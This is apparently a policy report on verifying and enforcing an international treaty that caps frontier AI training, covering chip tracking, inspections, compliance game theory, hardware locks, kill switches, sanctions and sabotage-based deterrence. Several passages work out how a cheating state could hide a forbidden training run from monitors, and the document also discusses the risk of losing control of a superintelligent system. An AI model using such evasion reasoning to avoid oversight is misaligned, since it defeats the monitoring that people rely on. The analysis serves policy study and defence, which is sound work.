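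A state could also split one training run among several sites linked over a network. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each would have 100,000 chips in total, but no single site would stand out in satellite images. Scher and Thiergart expect that a government determined to cheat would pay for this even if it made the run 30 per cent more expensive. They therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory and searching for secret buildings only as a supplement.

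Sales records are useful because so few companies make advanced AI chips. Even a classified government project has probably bought its chips from a supplier that kept records. But many existing chips are hard to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming owners. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Someone who had secretly linked 1 per cent of the 4.5 million chips without a named large owner could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 15 hours, if each chip worked like an H100.

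Knowing who owns AI chips doesn't reveal which buildings house them. Epoch AI has identified the data centres that hold about 15 per cent of the chips, though it looked only for large sites. A government could find more by questioning the companies in its own country. Checking a rival would be much harder if the rival made its own chips and held the factory records, as China increasingly could.

New chips are easier to control. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding a secure processor to each AI chip that could prove what the chip had been doing. Inspectors would check a random sample of finished devices, for example one in a thousand, for tampering. If a cheater had altered 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one. The chance would be 95 per cent with 3,000 altered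 devices but less than 10 per cent with 100. Random testing would therefore probably catch a plan to equip a whole data centre but miss a small theft.

Whistleblowers can report a hidden site of any size. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that they could help even if a developer divided its work among sites too small for satellite images to be of much use. The MIRI draft would protect them from punishment, cancel any secrecy contract that stopped them from speaking to inspectors, and offer asylum to them and their families. Scher and colleagues also considered paying them, but some governments might see that as bribing citizens to betray their country.

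The Soviet case is a reason not to rely on whistleblowers alone. The germ-weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet its first senior defector left more than a decade after it expanded. A small AI project would have far fewer people who could talk. Staff who feared the project might kill everyone would have a stronger motive to report it, but a government could recruit people who thought the danger was exaggerated.

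### What are the known chips doing?

A government could also cheat inside a data centre it had declared. Ten thousand H100s running at a realistic 40 per cent of peak speed would reach 10^24 FLOP in less than three days, using only 0.8 per cent of their yearly capacity. Inspectors who wanted to rule out a forbidden run by adding up the permitted work would therefore have to account for more than 99 per cent of the chips' time. The government could easily attribute a gap that size to broken chips and routine maintenance.

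Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between chips instead. Chips exchange far more data when training a model together than when answering users' questions. Inspectors could let groups of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but allow only a slow link to the rest of the building. The data centre could then keep serving customers but could not easily train a large model. This needs only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors wouldn't have to read anyone's code. But better methods of training over slow links would make the limit less reliable.

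Inspectors could also rerun a sample of a company's declared work and check that the results matched. This would require a data centre that both governments trusted not to leak the company's secrets. Building one could take years, because neither government would want to rely on chips its rival might have altered. The MIRI draft would require owners to switch off their chips if inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing.

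### Who can order an inspection?

Under Article X of the MIRI draft, any member can ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a place where it suspects forbidden work. The government concerned must let inspectors in within 24 hours of the order, and until then officials can search people and vehicles leaving the site. A day would be too short to remove thousands of chips without anyone noticing, but long enough to erase records of what they had been used to train.

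But the inspection goes ahead only if every member of the Executive Council agrees, and the council starts with two members, the United States and China. Either could block an inspection of its own sites or an ally's, and a third country that suspected one of them could not force a visit. The draft's routine monitoring of declared data centres needs no such vote, so the veto matters most for a secret building, where a cheater would most likely work.

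The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled this procedure, has the opposite default, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council votes within 12 hours to stop it. Even this stronger right may be difficult to use, since no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Governments may have feared revealing their intelligence sources or provoking an inspection in return.

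Without the veto, two rival powers might not have accepted inspections at all, because each would worry that the other might use a visit to spy on military sites. Each government could still learn something from a refusal, and would still have its spies and satellites. But a refusal can be ambiguous, because a government would have reason to keep inspectors out of a building whether it held secret AI chips or ordinary military secrets.

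Drafters could remove the vote of whichever state is facing inspection. The council has only two members, so the rival would then decide alone, but the draft already limits harassment. No country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year, and both the inspected and the requesting state must approve the inspectors. Drafters would also have to change the approval rule, because otherwise the inspected state could still reject every inspector.

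Inspectors making 20 visits a year will not find much unless intelligence agencies first narrow the search. Suppose the agencies have a list of 200 equally suspicious buildings, one of which contains the hidden chips. Inspectors would have a 10 per cent chance of finding them in the first year. If the owner could move the chips between visits, later years might be no better. If the agencies could shorten the list to 20 buildings, inspectors could visit them all in a year.

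### Why does MIRI cap hidden clusters at 16 chips?

The draft treaty lets people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored buildings. This limit is meant to make a forbidden run on unmonitored chips too slow to be practical. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so a thousand of them would reach 10^24 operations in 29 days, while sixteen would take about five years. Scher and colleagues estimate two years for sixteen chips because they assume faster, less precise arithmetic and chips that spend half their time on useful work.

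The cap of 16 H100s is partly a practical choice. Very few individuals own more than that, so hobbyists would be unlikely to break the rule by accident. A lower cap would be safer, but inspectors would have to search for equipment that could fit in a cupboard. A cap of 100 chips would be easier to enforce, but on the slower assumptions those chips could finish a forbidden run in less than ten months.

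The cap on chips gives weaker protection against changes to existing models. The draft bans further training of models made before the treaty if it takes more than 10^23 operations, a tenth of the limit for new models. Sixteen chips could reach that in about six months, so someone who already had a powerful model could break this rule without exceeding the cap.

A group could also combine 63 sets of 16 chips, each set in a different office. Together, these slightly more than 1,000 chips could complete a forbidden run in about a month if the links between them were fast enough. The draft bans this too, since it counts chips that work together over a network as one cluster. It also bans research into training methods that would make such links easier to use. But an inspector who found one office would see a legal number of chips.

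Better algorithms gradually weaken the cap even if nobody breaks it. The number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling to about a third each year, according to estimates cited by Scher and colleagues. If that continued, 16 chips could match a model that needs 10^24 operations today in less and less time:

| Years of progress | Operations needed | Time on 16 chips | Cap needed to keep it at five years |
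|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 5 years | 16 chips |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 20 months | 5 chips |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 7 months | 2 chips |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 10 weeks | Less than 1 chip |

A cheater could therefore finish sooner by waiting 18 months and then using the improved methods. They would be done about two and a half years from now, compared with five years if they began immediately with today's methods. Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, reduced the operations needed by a factor of about seven on its own. A similar discovery would cut the five-year run to about eight months.

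The same trend affects every other method of detection. Suppose a dangerous run needs 100,000 chips today. After about two years it would need only 10,000, near the limit of what satellites can reliably find. After four years it would need 1,000, and inspectors would depend mainly on sales records and people willing to talk. Tracking new chips would help, because the hidden ones would eventually wear out, but a cheater could keep using those for several years while the number needed kept falling.

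The MIRI team therefore wants to restrict research as well as chips, which would be harder to check. It estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. The draft would let American and Chinese officials interview such people, track where they work and place auditors in organisations that might be doing forbidden research. If several hundred experts left their jobs and moved to the same military base, an intelligence agency would probably notice. But a handful of people could work on a new method with ordinary computers, and they might not need many chips until the method worked.

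## Can reciprocity and shared benefits keep members in?

Each member has a reason to keep its promises because the others can stop complying if they discover a breach. This arrangement needs no world government, but it works only if members find breaches early enough to respond. They can strengthen it by reserving chips or trade for one another, so that a state that leaves loses access to these as well as the others' restraint.

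### When does compliance pay?

Two states decide each year whether to comply with a limit. A state gets T (temptation) in a year when it cheats and the other complies, R (reward) when both comply, and P (punishment) once both have abandoned the agreement. T is larger than R, and R is larger than P. Each state values the future less than the present, so it multiplies next year's payoff by a discount factor d between 0 and 1, the following year's by d², and so on.

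A state that always complies gets R every year, which is worth R/(1 − d) in total. A state that cheats gets T for the m years before the other notices and P every year afterwards, which is worth [T(1 − d^m) + P·d^m]/(1 − d). Compliance is at least as good as cheating if

d^m ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. How much a state has to care about the future then depends on how long a breach stays hidden:

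| Years before detection | Lowest d at which compliance pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.87 |
| 17 | 0.96 |

A government with a discount factor of 0.8 would narrowly prefer to comply if its rivals could detect a breach within three years, because complying is worth 15 and cheating about 14.8. If detection took five years, cheating would be worth 18.4, so it would prefer to cheat. Detection took roughly five years for the CFC-11 breach and seventeen for the Soviet germ-weapons programme.

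The discount factor also depends on how long a government expects the agreement to last. If it values next year's benefits at 0.95 of this year's but sees a 20 per cent chance each year that the treaty will collapse for some other reason, its effective discount factor is 0.76. It would then cheat if detection took three years.

The formula assumes that one breach ends cooperation forever, which is risky if inspectors can make mistakes. A temporary suspension is more forgiving, and fast detection makes it practical. With a discount factor of 0.8 and detection after one year, a cheater would lose more from two years without the other side's cooperation than it had gained. If detection took three years, the suspension would have to last 14 years, and few governments would believe a threat to keep it up for so long.

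### What if the cheater can win outright?

The formula also assumes that a cheater ends up with P once the others respond. This is reasonable for a trade dispute, but a secret AI project might give its owner a lead that nobody could reverse. The other state could abandon its own limit, but it would start from behind. If the cheater still gets 3 or more a year after discovery, it is no worse off than under mutual compliance, so no degree of patience makes compliance worthwhile.

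Fear of the race itself could still hold such an agreement together. Aarne and Petrie model two evenly matched blocs and give mutual compliance a value of 1. If one bloc breaks the agreement, the other does too once it finds out, and they race. Winning is worth U, while losing or a catastrophe is worth 0. If D is the chance of catastrophe and W is the first defector's chance of winning a race that avoids one, breaking the agreement is unattractive when

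U × (1 − D) × W < 1.

For example, if winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, a government should stay in unless it thinks its chance of winning is above 74 per cent. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56 per cent. An ambitious government is therefore much harder to hold to an agreement than one that mainly wants to keep its present position.

The model probably makes agreements look more stable than they are, because it treats defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would likely prefer conquest by humans to destruction by AI. If defeat is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the threshold in the first example falls from 74 to 68 per cent.

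The same calculation applies to a leading state deciding whether to join. If it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, values victory at 1.5 and faces a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, racing is worth 1.08 to it, slightly more than an equal agreement. The trailing state could make up the difference with concessions, such as a larger share of the permitted chips. If the leader thought the risk was 20 per cent, racing would be worth only 0.96 and it would need no concession. New evidence of danger could therefore persuade Washington to join an agreement as effectively as a better offer.

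### Suspending a treaty after a breach

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows states to respond reciprocally to a material breach. If one party to a two-party treaty commits such a breach, the other may end the treaty or suspend all or part of it. In a larger treaty, a state particularly affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. As with reservations, suspension between two states works for chip sales or inspection visits but not for a worldwide limit on training.

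Under Article 65, a government normally has to notify the other parties and wait at least three months for objections before it acts. In that time, 10,000 H100s could realistically do about 31 times the computation that the MIRI draft treaty permits in one training run. The convention allows an exception in cases of special urgency, and a government that had found a secret AI project would surely claim it.

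Suspension can end an agreement. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 of them. In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. After more than four years of failed diplomacy, the United States suspended its obligations in February 2019 and left the treaty in August. Within three weeks, it tested a missile with a banned range. It had a second reason to leave, because China had never been a party and had many such missiles. Scher and colleagues note that Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by the treaty either.

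The United States could reasonably argue that a limit binding only itself was worse than none. But leaving the treaty did not remove the Russian missiles, and it freed both sides to build more. If the main danger of a forbidden AI system is losing control of it, responding to a defector by building another would only add to the danger.

Members can instead suspend something that the violator values and that others can safely withhold. They could stop selling it chips, cut off its access to shared data centres or refuse its inspectors, while keeping their own training under the limit. The New START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons shows that governments can suspend some parts of an agreement and keep others. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and, as *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes, accused the United States of non-compliance. Both governments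 stopped exchanging data but said they would keep to the treaty's limits on warheads. This preserved some restraint for a time, though with less evidence that either side was complying, and the treaty has since expired.

### Benefits that only members get

A benefit reserved for members gives them something else to lose, but it has a limited effect on a secret cheater, who keeps collecting it until someone discovers the breach. In the example above, suppose membership brings an extra 1 a year. T and R both rise by 1, while P stays the same. If detection takes three years, the lowest discount factor at which compliance is worthwhile falls only from 0.79 to 0.74. A benefit of 4 would lower it to 0.63. Benefits work better against states that stay outside or leave openly, because members can withhold the benefits from them straight away.

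The Montreal Protocol used trade to keep members in. From 1990, members banned imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members. Later they also banned exports of the chemicals to non-members and refused products from them that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. An outsider could avoid the restrictions by showing that it met the protocol's limits, so members rewarded compliance and not just a signature. Each country that joined left outsiders with fewer places to buy and sell, which made staying out more costly. Eventually every country joined, and members seldom had to apply the restrictions.

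The economist William Nordhaus tested a broader version in *Climate Clubs* (2015). In his model, members adopt a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He divided the world into 15 regions and tried carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne, with tariffs from zero to 10 per cent. Without a tariff, he found no stable club that cut emissions much, which matches Barrett's result for treaties without penalties. At a carbon price of $25, a tariff of a few per cent brought in nearly every region. At $100, even a 10 per cent tariff left many regions outside, because complying cost them more than the tariff did.

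The club's tariff threat is believable because members can gain from carrying it out, since they collect the revenue and may get imports at lower prices. Refusing to sell chips, by contrast, loses the seller money. The loss is small when chips are scarce and another buyer is waiting, but it grows when supply catches up with demand. A chip embargo may therefore be hardest to maintain when chips are plentiful.

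Tariffs of this size would probably not stop a race for superintelligence. If Arvenia kept exporting $200 billion of goods a year to the members, a 3 per cent tariff would cost it at most about $6 billion a year. This might persuade it to report its data centres, but not to give up a system it expected to make it the world's strongest country. The club approach works better for countries that have a lot of trade to lose and little chance of winning a race.

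Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) applies the idea to AI. He proposes that the United States and its allies regulate their most advanced AI, share the benefits of safe AI with countries that accept the same rules, and keep outsiders from undermining the arrangement, partly by controlling access to chips. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer of civilian nuclear technology. That programme helped establish international inspections, but it also spread nuclear knowledge and equipment. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water. Sharing a data centre carries less of this risk than shipping chips abroad.

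The MIRI draft also uses access to chips as an inducement. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another and keep using them in monitored buildings, while exporters would normally have to refuse sales to outsiders. Outsiders could still rent computing time from members under inspection, though Scher and colleagues suggest that members could withdraw this access too if they needed more pressure. Civilian nuclear programmes accept a similar bargain, in which a country may have nuclear materials as long as inspectors can check how it uses them.

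Chips wear out, so a member would depend on continuing supplies. Sharing chipmaking equipment is more dangerous, because a country could join, build its own factories and then leave with a chip supply that nobody else controlled. The draft therefore presumes approval for sales of chips between members but not for sales of the equipment. It also allows the Executive Council to cap annual chip production, so that no member could stockpile chips for a quick departure.

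### Did Washington release Emirati chips in instalments?

The United States has tried something similar with the United Arab Emirates (UAE), although the deal does not limit AI training. Under a May 2025 agreement, it planned to approve the export of up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42. The UAE would match the shipments dollar for dollar with investment in the United States, according to The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025).

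The first licences followed an investment commitment. In October 2025, the Commerce Department approved several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for American customers, including Oracle, with projects in the UAE. A US official quoted in NDTV's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025) said the approval came after the UAE had made concrete plans to invest a matching amount. G42 got nothing in that round, and The Star's unnamed sources said later licences would depend partly on how the Emirati investment plans developed.

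The next approval, in November, allowed G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, about a third of G42's planned share for one year. The Commerce Department attached security and reporting conditions, according to Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*. The department's statement, as he reports it, did not mention investment. The early sales therefore came in instalments, but the evidence firmly ties only the first to investment.

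In July 2026, Washington largely replaced this approach with licence-free access. The UAE government, G42, its affiliate Core42 and a list of American companies no longer needed licences for advanced chips, though other buyers in the country still did. The official notice, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), refers to Emirati investment as well as military cooperation, trade and better export controls. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* describes the change as a reward for Emirati help in the war, including dozens of airstrikes.

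The one remaining condition that resembles an instalment is that G42 and Core42 have to become American companies by 6 April 2027 or reapply to keep their status. This gives the US government a definite date on which to continue or withdraw the benefit, and both companies know what they have to do.

Most of the deal was less clear. The UAE had promised to invest $1.4 trillion over ten years but had not divided the sum into specific projects, according to The Star, so neither side could easily tell whether the investment was on schedule. The Hindustan Times article also reports that the Emirati official who controls G42 had struck a deal with others to buy 49 per cent of a Trump family cryptocurrency company. The White House denied any conflict of interest. Other governments therefore cannot tell which Emirati actions earned the chips, or what they would have to do to get the same treatment.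 Chip access could encourage many countries at once to comply with an AI agreement only if the conditions for getting chips were published.

Instalments also become a weaker incentive near the end. If Arvenia expects five shipments and nothing afterwards, it has no reason to comply after the fifth. A continuing supply of replacements and repairs would give it a reason to stay for as long as it needed them.

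### Should chips enforce rules or only report?

Hardware could make reciprocity faster. The secure processor that Aarne and Petrie propose for AI chips could simply produce evidence of what the chip had been doing, which the owner would show to other members. Alternatively, it could enforce built-in rules by blocking forbidden work, such as a training run above an agreed size. Changing those rules would require all the members, or a large majority, to sign an update with their cryptographic keys.

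Aarne and Petrie think that chips which only provide evidence would probably make an agreement more stable than chips with fixed rules, because of what happens after someone cheats. Chips with fixed rules seem safer at first, because a government that wanted to start a forbidden run would have to break the protection or make new chips without it, which would take time.

If Arvenia secretly found a flaw that let it remove the rules from thousands of chips, its rivals would still have to obey them. They might need months to free their own chips, and Arvenia could block any update that required every member's signature. If the chips only provided evidence, Arvenia's rivals would notice when that evidence stopped or became inconsistent and could begin their own runs at once, so Arvenia would gain less from moving first.

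The earlier inequality shows how much this could matter. Suppose again that victory is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent. If moving first gives Arvenia a 55 per cent chance of winning against rivals who can respond quickly, breaking the agreement is worth about 0.74. Complying is worth 1, so Arvenia would comply. If its rivals' locked chips raise that chance to 85 per cent, breaking the agreement is worth about 1.15, and Arvenia would cheat. Both chances of winning are invented for illustration.

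But evidence-only chips leave every member with hardware it can immediately turn to forbidden work, so an agreement could collapse into a very fast race. Fixed rules would slow that collapse. They would also be better if a few hours of forbidden computing could give one state a decisive advantage, because evidence of the breach would arrive too late. Aarne and Petrie did not find such a rapid advantage particularly plausible in April 2025, but their judgement depends on how capable AI systems are and would need regular review.

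Their result also depends on governments believing that someone could win a race to superintelligence. If both governments were convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone, neither would want to start the race, and the greater worry would be a company or military unit that disagreed. Fixed rules would help against such a group because the group could not remove them just by ignoring its own government.

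Neither design is useful if members don't trust the hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each of two rival blocs could supply a security processor for every chip, and that the chip would lock if the two processors gave conflicting results. Alternatively, each bloc could make the tamper-resistant casing around the other's chips. In their illustration, duplicating the protection might raise its cost from 5 per cent of the chip's price to 10 per cent, which would be modest for an agreement that depended on it.

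Members could go further and give each other the power to switch chips off. Scher and colleagues mention permanent kill switches inside American and Chinese data centres, and chips that stop unless several countries keep renewing their licences. Either would let a member respond to a breach without building anything dangerous itself. But a government could also use the switch in an unrelated dispute. If three powers controlled the licences by majority vote, two of them could shut down the third's AI industry until it gave in. As a safeguard, members could let small groups of chips, and work already approved as safe, continue without a licence.

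### How hard should it be to leave?

Under the MIRI draft, a member can withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, a condition whose wording is common in arms control. The member must give 12 months' notice. During that time, it must either place all its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment under control approved by the Executive Council or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement goes beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties. After the member leaves, the others can still act against it if it tries to build superintelligence.

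The surrender requirement matters more than the length of the notice. A state that kept 10,000 H100s could exceed the draft's training limit less than three days after it left, whether it had given three months' notice or a year's. If it had surrendered the chips, it would have to build or smuggle in new ones.

But the states most likely to leave would be the least willing to disarm first. If a country outside the treaty were about to overtake the members, a member that withdrew to catch up would hardly destroy its own data centres first. It would more likely leave without following the procedure, so the clause's effect would depend on what the other members were prepared to do in response.

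North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty also shows how a state can manipulate a notice period. North Korea announced its withdrawal in March 1993, then suspended it one day before the three-month notice period expired. When it announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, it claimed that only one day of notice remained. Finke notes that many other members do not recognise the withdrawal. An AI treaty could prevent this by restarting the full notice period after any suspension.

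Finke considers exit from the point of view of a government deciding whether to join. Its view of AI's risks and benefits may change faster than its view of most other subjects, so it will probably prefer an agreement with a plausible way out. If it feels trapped, it may also be more likely to cheat. The paper assumes that members cannot switch off one another's chips and that at least one outsider has some ability to catch up.

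Under these assumptions, Finke recommends a five-year agreement that members can leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The notice period is this short because the fastest builders have completed a data centre for frontier AI in about four months. A member that saw an outsider start such a site could therefore be out of the agreement by the time the site was ready, whereas under a 12-month rule it would have to wait another eight months. If no outsider could realistically catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

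The five-year term would give members time to set up an organisation and agree on when to relax the training limit. If they could not agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A fixed term makes the first commitment easier to accept, but a known end date weakens conditional cooperation. In the payoff example, a state that could hide a breach for three years would gain 2 in each of the treaty's last three years and lose nothing when it ended. Developers could also prepare for a large training run on the day after it ended. Continuing the limit by default, with regular reviews, would be safer, though some governments would find that harder to sign.

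How easily members can leave a treaty affects both who joins and how long it lasts. Suppose Arvenia expects a ban to be worth 15 if all goes well but sees a one in five chance that it will regret joining. If it could then leave with a loss of 20, joining would be worth 8 on average. If it had to stay and lose 100, joining would be worth −8 and it would refuse. But easy exit makes a ban that needs every member less likely to last. If each of ten members had a 5 per cent chance of leaving in any year, the chance that all ten would remain after five years would be about 8 per cent. If difficult exit cut the yearly figure to 1 per cent, the chance would be about 61 per cent.

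Easy exit is better for agreements on reporting or shared computing, because a departure does little harm and the option attracts more members. A training ban needs stronger protection against departures, but its drafters could deal separately with the most understandable reason to leave, which is fear of being overtaken by an outsider. If an independent technical body found that an outsider was close to overtaking the members, they could all raise the training limit by a fixed amount while inspections continued. No member would then have to leave to protect itself, and one that left for another reason would still have to give up its chips.

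## What could members do to a defector or an outsider?

The threat of losing chips or trade may deter a state that depends on the other members, but it may not stop one that believes it is about to build a superintelligence it can control. For that case, the MIRI draft treaty provides for stronger responses, up to military attack.

### From a written question to an attack

Under Article XI of the draft, a member that suspects another sends it a formal query and informs the Executive Council. The suspected state must acknowledge the query within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Scher and colleagues modelled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for an explanation. They chose a shorter deadline because software changes quickly, and think even five days may be too long.

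In those five days, 10,000 H100s could realistically do 1.7 × 10^24 operations, more than the draft permits in one training run. If the council then ordered a challenge inspection at once, the state would have another day before it had to admit inspectors, bringing the total to about twice the limit. This process would still be much faster than suspending a treaty under the Vienna Convention, which usually requires three months' notice.

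If the council finds a violation, it can demand extra monitoring, order the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions". Taking away hardware would help most, but a government that has hidden chips is unlikely to hand them over.

Article XII defines protective actions. They include cyberattacks on an AI project, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres.

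| Response | Who decides | Deadline or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | Any member | Reply within five days |
| Challenge inspection | Executive Council, by consensus | Access within 24 hours |
| Extra monitoring, loss of hardware, call for sanctions | Executive Council | A finding that the state broke the agreement |
| Sabotage, seizure or attack | Any member | Credible evidence, with council review afterwards |

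A single member can bomb a data centre without the council's approval, though it needs that approval to inspect one. To attack, it must have credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence, or is about to, in breach of the draft's rules. The attack must be necessary and proportionate, and the member may not use it to seize territory or overthrow a government. The member must also publish a statement that identifies the targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The other members promise not to retaliate against an attack that meets these requirements.

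Under the draft, members should normally try sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council before they attack, except in emergencies and time-sensitive situations. A forbidden training run may take only days, so nearly every suspected run would qualify as time-sensitive. The rule would mostly restrain attacks on slower projects, such as a new chip factory.

Article XII applies equally to states that never joined. The MIRI Technical Governance Team also proposes milder measures that members could take against outsiders before suspecting a particular project. Members would ban imports of AI services developed in those countries and forbid their own citizens and companies from helping with banned research there. Researchers who moved abroad to continue such work would risk arrest. Members would also pay former AI developers to do safer research, which would make them more expensive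 for an outsider to hire.

### How American rules reach foreign factories

The United States already puts pressure on companies outside its territory. Under its foreign direct product rules, it claims authority over certain goods made abroad with American technology or equipment, even if they contain no American parts. It also claims authority over foreign goods if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of their value, usually 25 per cent.

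In 2020, the US Commerce Department extended these rules to chips that foreign factories made for the Chinese company Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September because it could not run its Taiwanese factories without American equipment. Huawei's revenue fell by more than a quarter the following year, partly because it had sold one of its phone brands. But by 2023, Huawei was selling a phone with a fairly advanced chip made in China.

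Allied governments can often gain exemptions from US export controls by adopting similar ones. When the United States restricted exports to Russia in February 2022, it exempted countries with comparable controls. South Korea was not on the first list, but it tightened its own controls and obtained an exemption within about two weeks. In December 2024, the United States extended its rules on chipmaking machines and exempted Japan and the Netherlands, but not South Korea or Taiwan.

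The Dutch government has objected more to American control over Dutch exports than to some of the restrictions themselves. In October 2023, Washington began requiring American licences to export two older ASML machines to advanced Chinese factories. In September 2024, the Dutch government introduced its own licence requirement for the same machines, so ASML could apply in The Hague instead. The MATCH Act would strain this arrangement by letting Washington override the Dutch if they didn't adopt matching rules.

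Allies have also refused to comply with American export controls. In June 1982, President Reagan barred European companies from using American-licensed technology to build a Soviet gas pipeline. The British and French governments ordered their companies to fulfil their contracts, and Reagan lifted the ban in November. The European companies could build much of the equipment themselves, whereas TSMC would struggle to replace its American machines. An AI coalition could use this kind of dependence to put pressure on companies that supply an outsider, but each use would give other countries a reason to develop equipment without American technology.

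### Do sanctions work?

The best-known count of how often sanctions work is in the 2007 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and colleagues. It judged 34 per cent of 204 cases from the First World War to 2000 at least partly successful. Sanctions with modest aims, such as freeing a prisoner, succeeded about half the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for those meant to weaken a country's military or force another major change.

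These rates depend heavily on what counts as success. The political scientist Robert Pape reviewed the 40 successes among the 115 cases in an earlier edition and accepted only five. In 18 of the others, he thought force had decided the outcome. The newer Global Sanctions Data Base relies largely on governments' own statements to judge success, and governments have reason to claim that their sanctions worked.

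The cases researchers can observe are also unrepresentative, because a state that fears sanctions may give in before anyone imposes them. Suppose 100 governments consider a forbidden AI project and the threat of sanctions deters 80. Sanctions then stop four of the remaining 20. A study of imposed sanctions would find a success rate of 20 per cent, although the policy had stopped 84 projects. To reduce this problem, the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions dataset includes threats among its more than 1,400 cases. But a researcher may still credit a threat with deterring a government that never seriously intended to go ahead.

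Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) argues that after the United States adopted firm sanctions laws in the 1970s, countries that depended on it rarely started nuclear weapons programmes because they feared sanctions. The countries that did start them tended to depend on it less, so sanctions on them usually failed. North Korea kept its weapons despite the sanctions that followed its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

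A credible threat of sanctions could keep many middle-sized countries out of an AI race. It would do less to deter China or the United States, and sanctions are too slow to stop a project already under way. The UN first imposed sanctions over Iran's nuclear programme in 2006, but Iran did not agree to strict limits until 2015. The United States left that agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions, and Iran began to exceed the limits the next year. To change course, a defector would therefore need time to feel the economic damage and some confidence that giving in would end the sanctions.

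### Deterrence without a treaty

States might stop each other from building superintelligence even without an agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. They expect that if one country tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, first through covert operations and cyberattacks and eventually with missiles. The expectation of sabotage should deter countries from trying.

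The name deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, the threat of nuclear retaliation, but the two work differently. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how much a successful nuclear first strike would have to be worth before a state would attempt it:

V* = [I + (1 − π)D] / π.

Here π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can respond, D is the damage from retaliation if that fails, and I is the upfront cost. With I = 1 and D = 100, a state with a 50 per cent chance of success would need a prize worth 102 to justify attacking, and one with a 10 per cent chance would need 910. Missiles that can survive an attack therefore make a first strike very unattractive.

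In the paper's model, nothing similar restrains a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at a wide range of tasks. The winner dominates the loser so completely that the loser cannot retaliate. Waiting does not keep a country safe either, because both countries suffer if the winner loses control of its system.

MAIM is supposed to solve this problem by stopping the project before anyone wins. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, describes the comparison with nuclear deterrence as mainly a teaching aid. It argues that sabotage does not have to be retaliation, and that the victim doesn't need to know who did it, as long as the victim expects the project to fail.

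The threat of sabotage can deter a dangerous AI project only if governments believe that sole control of superintelligence would bring dominance, and recognise the project while they can still disrupt it. Sabotage must also be likely enough to succeed that the project is not worth attempting.

The hypothetical government described earlier would gain 60 from a superintelligence it controlled, lose 40 if it lost control, and get 15 from an intact ban. If it is 70 per cent confident of keeping control, the expected value of pursuing superintelligence is 30. If successful sabotage would leave it with nothing, it would prefer the ban only if it expected sabotage to succeed at least half the time. If rivals could also impose a further loss of 20 when sabotage succeeded, a 30 per cent chance of success would be enough. But imposing that loss might require attacks on power stations or ports, which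 carry a greater risk of war.

### Can rivals see the danger, and can they stop it?

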